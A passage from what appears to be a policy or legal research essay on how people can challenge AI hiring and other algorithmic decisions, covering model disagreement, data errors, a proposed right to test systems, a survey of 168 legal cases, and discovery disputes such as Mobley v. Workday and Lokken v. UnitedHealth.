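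*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same measure, which it calls the "conflict ratio", and shows how to estimate it. The developer retrains the model many times on resampled data with varied settings and keeps the versions that are accurate enough. With decision trees, a close estimate takes few models. On the COMPAS reoffending data, 500 trees disagreed about 48% of people, close to the 52% from an exhaustive search that found more than two million trees. However, a looser accuracy requirement will usually produce more disagreement. In the paper's experiment on employment data, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, and a tree could be 10 percentage points less accurate and still qualify.

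In the payroll case, the vendor can't retrain the provider's language model, and the provider is very unlikely to train 20 versions of it. The vendor could instead run the CV through several companies' models. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models gave different final judgements on 39% of CVs. But one model gave higher scores than the other two, so some of this disagreement might disappear if each model had its own cut-off. The vendor would also struggle to show that the models were equally accurate, because nobody knows how well the rejected candidates would have done the job.

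### Wrong data about the person

Errors in the data are much easier to prove. If the tool dropped the second page of the applicant's CV, comparing her original with the extracted text would show it, if the vendor still has that text. Suppose the vendor runs the complete CV 20 times and gets an average score of 76, compared with 64 for the first page alone. With the complete CV, she would have been shortlisted.

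Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this is enough for an epistemic challenge if the model is correct. The employer can hardly dispute that the model is correct without admitting that it doesn't trust its own tool. The correction also has to change the result. If the complete CV averaged 67, the mistake she found would not have affected the decision.

To use this kind of evidence, she needs to see her data and have what-if access, which lets her submit a limited number of changed inputs and see the results. The vendor can provide both through its ordinary black-box access to the model, as long as the provider still runs the right version.

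### Overlooked facts

Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important. A student accused of cheating because a detector flagged their essay might produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning new facts that would change the decision if the decision-maker considered them along with the old ones.

Suppose 64% of people with CVs like the applicant's would do the job well, but 85% of those who have also run a payroll as a temporary worker at the same company would. The applicant has done this, but she left it off her CV because the online form had no space for temporary work. If the cut-off is 70%, including this fact moves her from below the cut-off to above it.

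Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds only for a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose an employer accepts applicants who have at least a 0.70 chance of doing well, and everyone in a group has a 0.71 chance. The employer accepts them all and is wrong about 29% of them. If a new fact splits the group into equal halves at 0.69 and 0.73, the employer rejects the first half and is wrong about 48% of the whole group. Using the new fact can still be the better policy if a bad hire harms the employer much more than missing a good one, as the high cut-off implies.

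The applicant does not need access to the model, but someone at the employer has to be willing to read the new evidence. In practice, nobody will have a figure like 85%, so she has to persuade the recruiter that her temporary work matters.

| Evidence | What a challenge requires | Who holds it in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | Several models and proof that they are about equally accurate | The provider could retrain its model; the vendor could compare different companies' models; nobody has outcomes for rejected candidates |
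| Wrong data | The data the tool used, proof of the correct data, and reruns | The vendor has the extracted text and can rerun the case; the applicant has her CV |
| Overlooked facts | Documents and a person with authority to consider them | The applicant has the documents; the employer has the authority |

### A right to test the system

Stewart would let people look for evidence before they sue or hire a lawyer. The proposal differs from a counterfactual explanation because the affected person, not the company, decides which details to change. It draws partly on a survey of legal cases, which the next section covers.

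The right would apply whenever an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone, even if a human made the final choice. The person would have 30 days to request access to a test portal. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application, and the portal would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking for each, but no information about the model's internals. The portal would have to run the version of the model used in the decision. If the company had not kept that version, the adjudicator would presume in her favour, much as courts may when a party loses evidence it had a duty to preserve.

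Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change moves her across the cut-off.
- A change moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- She was within 10 percentile points of the cut-off, and a change moves her by more than 5.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with older people.

Suppose a job applicant shows that changing a detail in her application changes the AI model's decision. Her appeal would not automatically reverse the decision. An independent adjudicator would first ask whether that detail should have been irrelevant to the job, and the company would have to justify the different result. If the company had no good answer, she would get relief.

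Stewart illustrates this with a hypothetical 58-year-old, Maria, who applies for a senior engineering job. A screening tool scores her 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60, and she tests four changes.

| Change | New score | Does the new CV describe an equally qualified person? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Unclear, because her career would now start about a decade before she graduated |
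| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | Yes, but the change alters both apparent sex and ethnicity |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Unclear, because the two phrases describe different kinds of work |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | No, because these are different technologies |

Stewart's rules require a change to preserve whatever is relevant to the job, so only the name change is a clean test. It is also the only change that leaves Maria below the threshold, though it might still support an appeal if it moved her ranking far enough. Maria would do better to delete her graduation year than to change it, because the rest of her CV would stay consistent. The 0.71 is still suspicious and the employer should have to explain it, but it doesn't establish age discrimination.

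### Random variation

A language model can give the same CV different scores, which makes Stewart's first threshold too easy to meet. Suppose the payroll applicant's scores again average 64 with a standard deviation of 4. Her unchanged CV would reach the cut-off of 70 in about 7% of runs. If she used her 50 queries to test 50 rewordings that made no real difference, she would have a 97% chance of getting at least one score of 70 or more. With ten rewordings, the chance would be about half.

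Stewart set the 15-point threshold to exceed this noise, which was 2 to 5 percentile points in informal tests, but concedes that the estimate needs proper validation. The 5-point threshold for near misses leaves hardly any margin above the noise. Turning down the model's randomness would reduce the noise but not eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict in 7.9% of repeated trials with the temperature at zero.

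Comparing many versions at once also exaggerates differences. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on profiles that were identical except for the name, using six names. An early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six results with the difference between two identical runs, and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The researchers then proved that chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25. In the payroll case, two runs of the same CV would differ by 4.5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six runs would differ by about 10.

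The applicant should therefore repeat a few tests many times. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) recommends measuring how much identical requests vary before attributing a difference to a name. With 50 queries, half as many as in the name test described earlier, she could still measure the effect of a man's name to within about 2.2 points. Testing five separate changes would leave about eight runs of each version and widen the margin to about 4 points. Stewart expects two to five queries per factor to be enough, which seems optimistic for a language model. The portal's confidence interval could solve much of this problem, provided the vendor calculated it from repeated runs that did not count towards the 50.

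Even a real effect may show that a tool is unreliable for everyone, rather than that it discriminates. An applicant might find, for example, that a trivial rewording of her résumé puts her on the shortlist. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote invented résumés without changing the qualifications. They padded the text, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the style, or imitated the errors that software makes when it extracts text from a file. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates came out differently. The models were small, and many of these changes may have been between near-equals, since a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified.

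### Gaming, secrecy and retired models

Employers may worry that applicants will use the portal to learn how to beat the tool. Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to map a complicated scoring system, and that fair housing groups in the United States have sent matched test applicants to landlords since 1968 without widespread gaming. But an applicant like Maria doesn't need to map the system. She needs only to learn that "Spring Boot" scores well and put it on her next CV. This does little harm if she knows Spring Boot, and career advisers already give such tips. If she doesn't know it, the employer would have to catch the lie as it would any other.

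Applicants who pool their results are a bigger concern, and Stewart suggests looking for coordinated patterns of queries. Stewart also suggests a limit of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, which contradicts the 50 queries per decision. With 10 queries, the payroll applicant could measure the effect of her name to within about 5 points, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

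Vendors could cheat too, by making the portal fairer than the live tool. Stewart proposes surprise checks by regulators, logs that show whether the vendor processes test queries differently, and penalties for vendors that do. The applicant can do a rough check herself by submitting her unchanged CV to the portal several times. If its average score is 80, something has changed since she got 64.

A single applicant's queries seem to pose little risk to trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that query access may expose proprietary information, but a portal that returns only numbers would not reveal the model's weights or the system prompt. A competitor could learn more by submitting many fake applications, which is a good reason to verify identities and limit queries. Cost is also a minor obstacle, since 50 queries would cost less than $4 at the Mythos Preview prices used earlier.

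The version requirement is harder to meet because the vendor can't preserve a model it reaches only through the provider's API. An applicant rejected shortly before the provider retires the model could ask for a test in time and still find the model gone. Under Stewart's rule, the vendor would then start at a disadvantage because of the provider's decision. That may be fair to the applicant, who had even less control over that decision. The rule would also give vendors a reason to negotiate for longer access, use models they can store, or run a standard set of tests before a model is retired.

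### Reversal or review

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that all three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. That seems true of wrong data. If the complete CV reliably scores 76, the employer should shortlist the applicant, although this does not entitle her to the job. Overlooked facts can also justify shortlisting her once a recruiter accepts them.

Disagreement between models is a weaker basis for reversal. When equally good models disagree about an applicant, the employer has no reason to prefer either result. If they disagreed about half of the four hundred applicants, the employer could not interview all of those affected. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for people with high conflict ratios, rather than automatic reversal. That suits hiring better than cheating cases, where a school should probably drop an accusation if equally good detectors disagree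 and it has no other evidence.

Disagreement between models may also be less common or less permanent than it looks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many equally good models can still make mostly the same predictions about individuals. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm that adjusts two conflicting models until their predictions nearly match, without making either less accurate. But low measured disagreement doesn't prove that a decision was sound, because the developer may have trained models that were too similar.

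Human review can also stop a disagreement between models from affecting the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models put 73.2% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be random. The experiment can't rule out an effect of about 1 point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of these applicants got in. Still, the officers read whole applications and used no cut-off. The payroll recruiter, by contrast, never opened a file that scored below 70, so any arbitrariness in the score directly affected the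 outcome.

### One case and a group

With enough runs of the model, the applicant can show that a man's name would have raised her score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cautions that such a test shows what influences the model but doesn't establish what causes outcomes in the world. For example, the recruiter might have rejected her at the next stage even with a higher score.

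Her result also can't show that the tool disadvantages women as a group, however often she repeats the test, because every run uses the same CV. The name might have the opposite effect on another CV. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), language models scored candidates under different names, from either the full résumé or a single evaluative sentence that another model had written about it. With only the sentence, the racial bias in one direction disappeared, but the spread of scores between names roughly doubled. Many individuals could have found that their name changed their score, even though no group was worse off on average.

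A group can also face a disadvantage that no personal test would detect. In four of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, names consistently shifted scores by 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the random variation, and white men's names scored lowest. On the payroll tool's scale, this would be about 1 point, less than the 2.2-point margin of a 50-query test. Averages across jobs can hide differences too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names on scores but found signs of one for particular combinations of model and job.

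Stewart suggests that people share their results to reveal patterns. The shared results would be misleading if people who found nothing didn't report it. An equality body could avoid this by asking the vendor to run the same name test on a random sample of all four hundred CVs, whether or not the applicants had complained.

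## What happened in appeals, lawsuits and public challenges

Stewart proposes a right to test a system, but for now people who want to challenge an automated decision have to use courts, regulators, internal appeals or the press. Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases is the largest collection of evidence on how such challenges turn out. In those cases, claimants nearly always won if they saw some evidence about the system and nearly always lost if they saw none.

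### A survey of 168 cases

Stewart searched legal databases, US regulators' published actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' records for cases from 2012 to 2025. Each case had to involve an algorithm that played a material part in a decision against someone, a formal attempt to challenge it, and either an outcome or enough history to classify. The cases range from hiring and credit to policing, welfare and social media. Forty-eight cases were still running, which left 120 with a result.

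Claimants had "full" access if they obtained the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. They had "partial" access if they saw outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. A success was a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding against the company or agency, or a settlement of at least $50,000. On these definitions, claimants succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases with some access (93%) and in 1 of 11 without any (9%). Claimants with partial access did at least as well as those with full access, succeeding in 56 of 58 cases compared with 45 of 51. All six losses with full access were in suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a US law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

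Stewart also rated how well the organisation had explained its decision. The table shows how many claimants succeeded.

| Explanation | With access to evidence | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors and figures | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General categories only | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Better explanations made no visible difference in either column. Four people got a detailed explanation but no evidence to check it against, and all four lost. This is consistent with the earlier argument that having an explanation is different from being able to test it, but four cases are weak evidence.

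Stewart did all the coding. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later, Stewart gave 47 the same access rating, but someone else might have rated them differently. The rule for borderline cases is a bigger problem. Stewart coded these cases as partial access if the claimant could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as no access if the claim stayed general. Claimants with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule itself creates part of the link between access and winning.

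Some claimants won access itself, so their cases can't show that access helps people win. An Italian case over software that assigned teachers to schools counts as a success with full access because it ended with the source code disclosed. A French case over an unemployment-benefit algorithm counts as a success for a similar reason.

The losses without access are also varied. In three, Uber or Lyft drivers lost because they had agreed to arbitration, and evidence about the algorithm would not have changed that. Two others were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action on them.

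The totals don't quite agree either. The main results have 11 resolved cases without access, the table on explanations has 13, and the case list in the appendix has 14. The same list has 94 successes in 101 cases with access, rather than 101 in 109. Stewart describes the Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn disputes as losses despite access, but the list marks all three as having no access. The percentages are nearly the same whichever count is used.

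Some entries on the list look wrong. It counts *People v. Wakefield*, a New York case about DNA software, as a success with full access to the source code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that New York's highest court held that the defendant did not need the code. The list also includes *Gonzalez v. Google* among its six platform cases with full access, but the paper cites a commentator who observed that the only factual material on how the recommendation algorithm worked was a screenshot of a YouTube search.

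Selection would still be a problem even with perfect coding, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Government agencies obtained evidence in every resolved case they brought, but they also choose their cases carefully and have the money to pursue them.

The survey suggests that claimants who see nothing of a system rarely succeed in court, and that those who succeed often do so without seeing inside it. More than half of the successes came with partial access, often just to outputs or a pattern across many people. This is mildly encouraging for the rejected payroll applicant, because scores and shortlists are easier to get than a model's weights. However, the survey doesn't show that access would have made the losing claimants win.

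### Needing evidence to get evidence

In US lawsuits, each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. A claimant first has to show that the evidence matters to the case and that producing it would not be disproportionately costly. Cen and colleagues studied 13 disputes or groups of disputes over algorithms and found that this often becomes circular. The claimant needs to know what the system does to justify a request, but the company doesn't have to reveal that until the claimant has justified it. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

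Cen and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. It calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the sample than if they had not. They found 24 criminal cases in which the defence fought for the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. Under the older *Frye* standard, which requires that experts generally accept a method, state courts refused in 12 of 13 cases. Under *Daubert*, which makes testability an explicit factor, state courts refused in all three cases and a federal court granted access in one.

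In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose the program's code. It reasoned that the defence had not shown it needed the code, because its expert already understood the method from published articles and patents. But a description of a method can't reveal a mistake in the program that carries it out.

A New Jersey court reached the opposite result in *Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The defence could point to FST, a similar program whose code left out some of the DNA data in a way that nobody had noticed from its documentation. Experts had been able to examine FST's code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in an earlier case. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The company had offered the defence access to the code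 only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes, and with an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court set less onerous terms.

*Loomis* (2016) concerned a six-year prison sentence that a Wisconsin judge imposed after seeing Eric Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier. Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 facts about him that went into them, but he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed those facts or whom it compared him with. The state's Supreme Court held that this access was enough for a fair process, but required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

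The payroll applicant would be in much the same position as Loomis if she learned only her score and the text the tool had read. *Pickett* suggests that evidence from a comparable system can help justify access to a tool when its faults can't be found without that access. If an audit had found that another vendor's tool dropped the second page of CVs, she would have a concrete reason to ask whether this one did too.

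A company can also use the stages of a lawsuit to keep a claimant from getting the evidence needed to proceed. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. The judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the software, and that phase confirmed that there were nearly two dozen tools. State Farm's witnesses could not answer questions about how the tools worked because this was outside the phase's scope. State Farm then tried to skip to the decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action, arguing that the evidence already ruled one out. In June 2025 the judge refused and ordered the next phase of discovery.

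### What claimants lack, and who holds it

Cen and colleagues list seven resources that companies usually have and claimants don't. The table applies them to the payroll case.

| Resource | What the applicant might need it for |
|---|---|
| Model | Running altered versions of her CV |
| Data | Looking for bias in the examples the model learned from |
| Documentation | Finding out why the vendor chose its prompt and settings |
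| Logs | Seeing what the tool read and how it scored her and others |
| Expertise | Writing a precise request and answering the company's experts |
| Computing power | Running thousands of tests |
| Infrastructure | Using software that runs and records the tests |

They argue that one resource can partly replace another. For example, good logs and documentation might make up for not having the model. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, support this for some tasks.

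A case can suffer badly without expertise, which gets less attention than models or data. In a suit over MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the claimants had won access to a great many records before the court barred their algorithm expert from testifying. Their lawyers had presented him as a rebuttal witness, but his evidence belonged in their main case, for which they had not filed the required report.

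In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two machines that it controlled. After more than 150 hours of searching, the publishers lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way they had used the machine. The case also shows that a court can order an AI company to produce its logs when the company is a defendant. In December 2025, OpenAI was under an order to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs.

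The AI company is often not a defendant, though. US claimants can subpoena companies they haven't sued, but courts protect those companies from burdensome requests more strongly than they protect defendants. If the payroll applicant sued only the employer, both the vendor and the provider would have this extra protection. A similar problem arose in Houston, where the school district used software from SAS to rate its teachers. SAS refused to reveal its source code to the teachers or the district, so the district had no code to hand over.

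In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. A publisher objected to disclosing a copyrighted questionnaire used in the formula, and the court ordered a plan for letting people see and use the relevant parts, under restrictions. The state also had to produce the formula's weights, its training data and each person's inputs and results. It had no accuracy tests to produce because it had never done any. The court found the formula constitutionally deficient and ordered the state to redesign it and test it regularly. This is probably the best example here of deep access helping people win, although the formula was far simpler than a language model.

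Courts can't order a company or government department to produce records that don't exist. In a Connecticut case over CrimSAFE, a tool that screens tenants for criminal records, the company had recorded race only for applicants the tool matched to a record. Without figures for everyone else, the claimants could not calculate how much more often it flagged Black or Hispanic applicants. They obtained the tool's settings and training materials but still lost their housing discrimination claim. In Canada, refused visa applicants asked for the spreadsheets that officers had used to view their files, but the immigration department deleted the spreadsheets daily.

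### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use when a claimant asks for access:

1. Compare what each side has. The request goes ahead only if the claimant can't prove the claim with what she has now, but could prove it with the company's level of access.
2. Compare the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The claimant's benefit divided by the company's risk must be at least as high for the request as for the baseline.
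3. Let the company offer an alternative, such as supervised testing. The alternative must be equally useful for the claim and must not lower the ratio.

In the payroll case, the baseline might be an account on the vendor's tool, the system prompt and some anonymised applications. Suppose a judge values the benefit at $40,000 and the risk at $4,000, a ratio of 10. If the applicant also asks for the anonymised scores of all four hundred candidates, the benefit might rise to $60,000 and the risk to $5,000. This raises the ratio to 12, so the request passes.

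The baseline is the most useful part of the test. It guarantees some access to a claimant with a recognised claim, and a company can't defeat the whole request by calling its system a trade secret. The arithmetic is less convincing, because Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access. If a large model cost $100 million to train, access to its weights would count as a $100 million benefit even if the weights had little to do with the claim. If supervised inspection reduced the provider's risk to $5 million, the ratio would be 20 and the request would pass, unless a judge had already rejected it as irrelevant in the first step.

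The ratio can also block a useful request. Logs worth $100,000 to the claimant, with a risk of $20,000, have a ratio of 5 and would fail the baseline of 10, although a judge might well think them worth ordering. The test would probably work better as a list of questions for a judge than as a formula.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that Workday's software led to his rejection from more than a hundred jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley had no access to the software, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let his main discrimination claims proceed, holding that the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated screening plausible. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

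In discovery, Mobley's lawyers then asked for data that Workday had used to check its Candidate Skills Match feature for bias. Cen and colleagues report that Workday replied that there was no evaluation data because the feature was "an algorithm, not a model". But Workday had said in a fact sheet that it had tested the feature for bias. Its lawyers had also instructed it to carry out internal audits, which Workday claimed were confidential legal material.

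A magistrate judge largely sided with Workday on 29 May 2026. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the bias-testing data was privileged because Workday's attorneys had selected it to give legal advice. They advise other companies to organise their bias testing the same way. If companies do, applicants may find it harder to get the best evidence of whether a tool discriminates.

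The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the data, but its contracts don't give it a legal right to demand the data from customers, so the court held that Workday did not control it. Some customers had told the claimants to ask Workday. The court encouraged the parties to work this out themselves.

The table lists what happened to the main requests in this case and in *Lokken*, the health insurance case discussed next.

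| Case | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley* | Names of employers using the AI features | Ordered |
| *Mobley* | Data used to train the skills model | Workday agreed to produce it |
| *Mobley* | Bias-testing data | Refused as privileged |
| *Mobley* | Customers' applicant data | Refused because Workday did not control it |
| *Mobley* | Workday's reports on its own workforce | Ordered |
| *Lokken* | Identities of individual patients | Ordered |
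| *Lokken* | Documents on the tool's design, approval and use | Ordered |
| *Lokken* | Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines | Refused |

The list of employers reported in The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* is useful because an applicant may not know which rejections involved the tool. The workforce reports are less useful because they don't show how the tools scored applicants at other companies, though they may show whether Workday knew of disparities in its own hiring, where it uses the same tools.

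The claimants faced difficulties besides access. Two days before the motion for class certification was due, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* that their lawyers "appear to have done little to complete the discovery needed" for certification. Lawyers with more resources might have obtained more under the same rules.

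In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case let claims under California law proceed (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also points out that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

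As these arguments show, the circle can continue long after a case gets past its first stage. Workday's or its customers' records could show whether the tool scored a particular applicant, but the applicant's own records usually can't. Workday also has an argument that doesn't depend on missing records. Claimants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The similarity would be strong evidence if the rejection rates were also the same, but most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway.

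### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In *Lokken*, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut short care in nursing homes and similar facilities. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doctors make the decisions. This defence has partly worked against the company, because it had promised patients in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide. If the tool effectively decided, UnitedHealth may have broken its contract. The contract claims are going ahead, and the patients didn't need to see inside the model to bring them.

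UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages, with the first limited to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. In September 2025 a magistrate judge refused, partly because the company might lose at the first stage and everyone would have to repeat much of the work. The first stage would have excluded evidence of how often staff departed from the tool's prediction across all patients. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't.

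The instructions to staff, performance targets and internal messages that the court ordered could reveal a good deal about how much freedom doctors had, which source code would not show. The refusal of access to the code and rules matters more if the patients need to prove that the predictions themselves were wrong.

### Insurance and benefit appeals

Cen and colleagues write that nH Predict had an error rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, according to the patients' complaint. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% describes a tiny and probably unusual group, so it does not measure how often the tool was wrong overall.

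Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans for older and disabled Americans, must report to the government how they handle requests to approve care in advance. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that the plans refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals, or slightly under 10% of all refusals.

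People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the four-fifths reversal rate overstates the share of all refusals that were wrong. The US health department's inspector general got a better estimate in 2022 by having experts review a random sample of refusals from 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Many patients with a good case may therefore never appeal.

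None of these figures isolate the effect of access to an AI system. The data doesn't record whether software recommended a refusal or what the patient learned about it. Appeals often succeed because a doctor sends more medical evidence, which doesn't require access to a model. To measure the effect, an insurer could randomly choose some refused patients, send them the tool's prediction and the data behind it, and see whether they appealed or won more often than the rest.

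Michigan's MiDAS system gives some idea of the errors a weak appeal process can miss. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made findings of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. It sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account, and if they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud and charge them up to four times the benefits they had received. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. People needed a proper notice, the reason for the accusation and someone to read their reply, but most would not have needed the source code.

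### Source code in Spain and a whole model in Rotterdam

The Spanish foundation Civio spent years trying to get the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had already reported, without the code, that the program refused the discount to some people entitled to it. The government argued that releasing the code would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. The court treated transparency about programs that decide people's rights as part of the public's right to information.

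In Rotterdam, journalists got much more material without a high court ruling. The city had used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code, the trained model and, apparently by accident, its training data. It published its analysis with the magazine *Wired* in 2023. The journalists ran invented people through the model and found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch, among others.

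The difference in access suited the two systems. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so a programmer can read the code and look for a rule that departs from the law. Rotterdam's model was trained on more than 12,000 past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person. Its code alone would have shown little about which people it flagged, so the journalists needed the trained model to run their tests. The payroll vendor's tool combines fixed code with a learned model, so a full examination would need both kinds of access.

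Neither disclosure reversed anyone's decision by itself. Rotterdam had already suspended its model in 2021, after criticism from outside reviewers including the city's own audit office, so the journalists' analysis cannot have caused the suspension. The analysis did give the public a far more detailed account of what had gone wrong. Both cases relied on rights to information held by public bodies, and an applicant to a private employer usually can't use those rights.

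### Winning without technical access

An applicant with no special access helped bring about one of the best-known American cases on automated hiring. iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, rejected a woman who had given her real date of birth. She applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. The agency alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Stewart codes this as a case with full access, but the first important evidence came from the second application, a counterfactual test that anyone could have run through the ordinary form.

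That test worked because the alleged rule was crude and the result was immediate. The payroll applicant could try the same test, but with a language model, a single interview offer might be due to chance. She might also break the employer's rules by submitting false details.

Other claimants have won because a system was secret. In the Houston case, the teachers' expert saw part of the source code but could not reproduce their ratings, because each rating depended on every other teacher's data. In 2017 the judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed and said the remedy for secret, unverifiable scores was to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Stewart's list does not include this case.

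In 2020, a Dutch court took a similar approach to SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The state would not disclose the risk model, even to the court. The judges ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. Stewart codes this as another successful challenge with full access, which seems to be a mistake.

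In both cases the public body had to justify its use of the system, so secrecy counted against it. Private employers in the United States generally have no such due process duty. Stewart's one success without access also involved a public agency. California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

### The EU's new rules on product liability

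EU countries must apply a new directive on defective products from 9 December 2026, and it addresses the circular barrier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If someone claiming compensation presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

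These rules could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program. They would do very little for the payroll applicant because they cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or a lost job opportunity. They apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The duty to disclose falls on the defendant, so national law decides what a claimant can get from a company she has not sued.

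A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to covering her situation by letting courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence for a wider range of damages claims. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

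## Giving outsiders evidence without handing over the model

Companies that fight disclosure in court often argue that it would reveal trade secrets. This argument is much weaker if an outsider can test a model without getting a copy of it. Several methods allow this, and some now work on large models. The table compares them with the simplest alternative, publishing the weights.

| Method | What goes in | What the outsider learns | What stays hidden | Whom or what she must trust | Main cost |
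|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | A program to run beside the model | The program's output | Weights | The provider | Computing, and staff to review programs |
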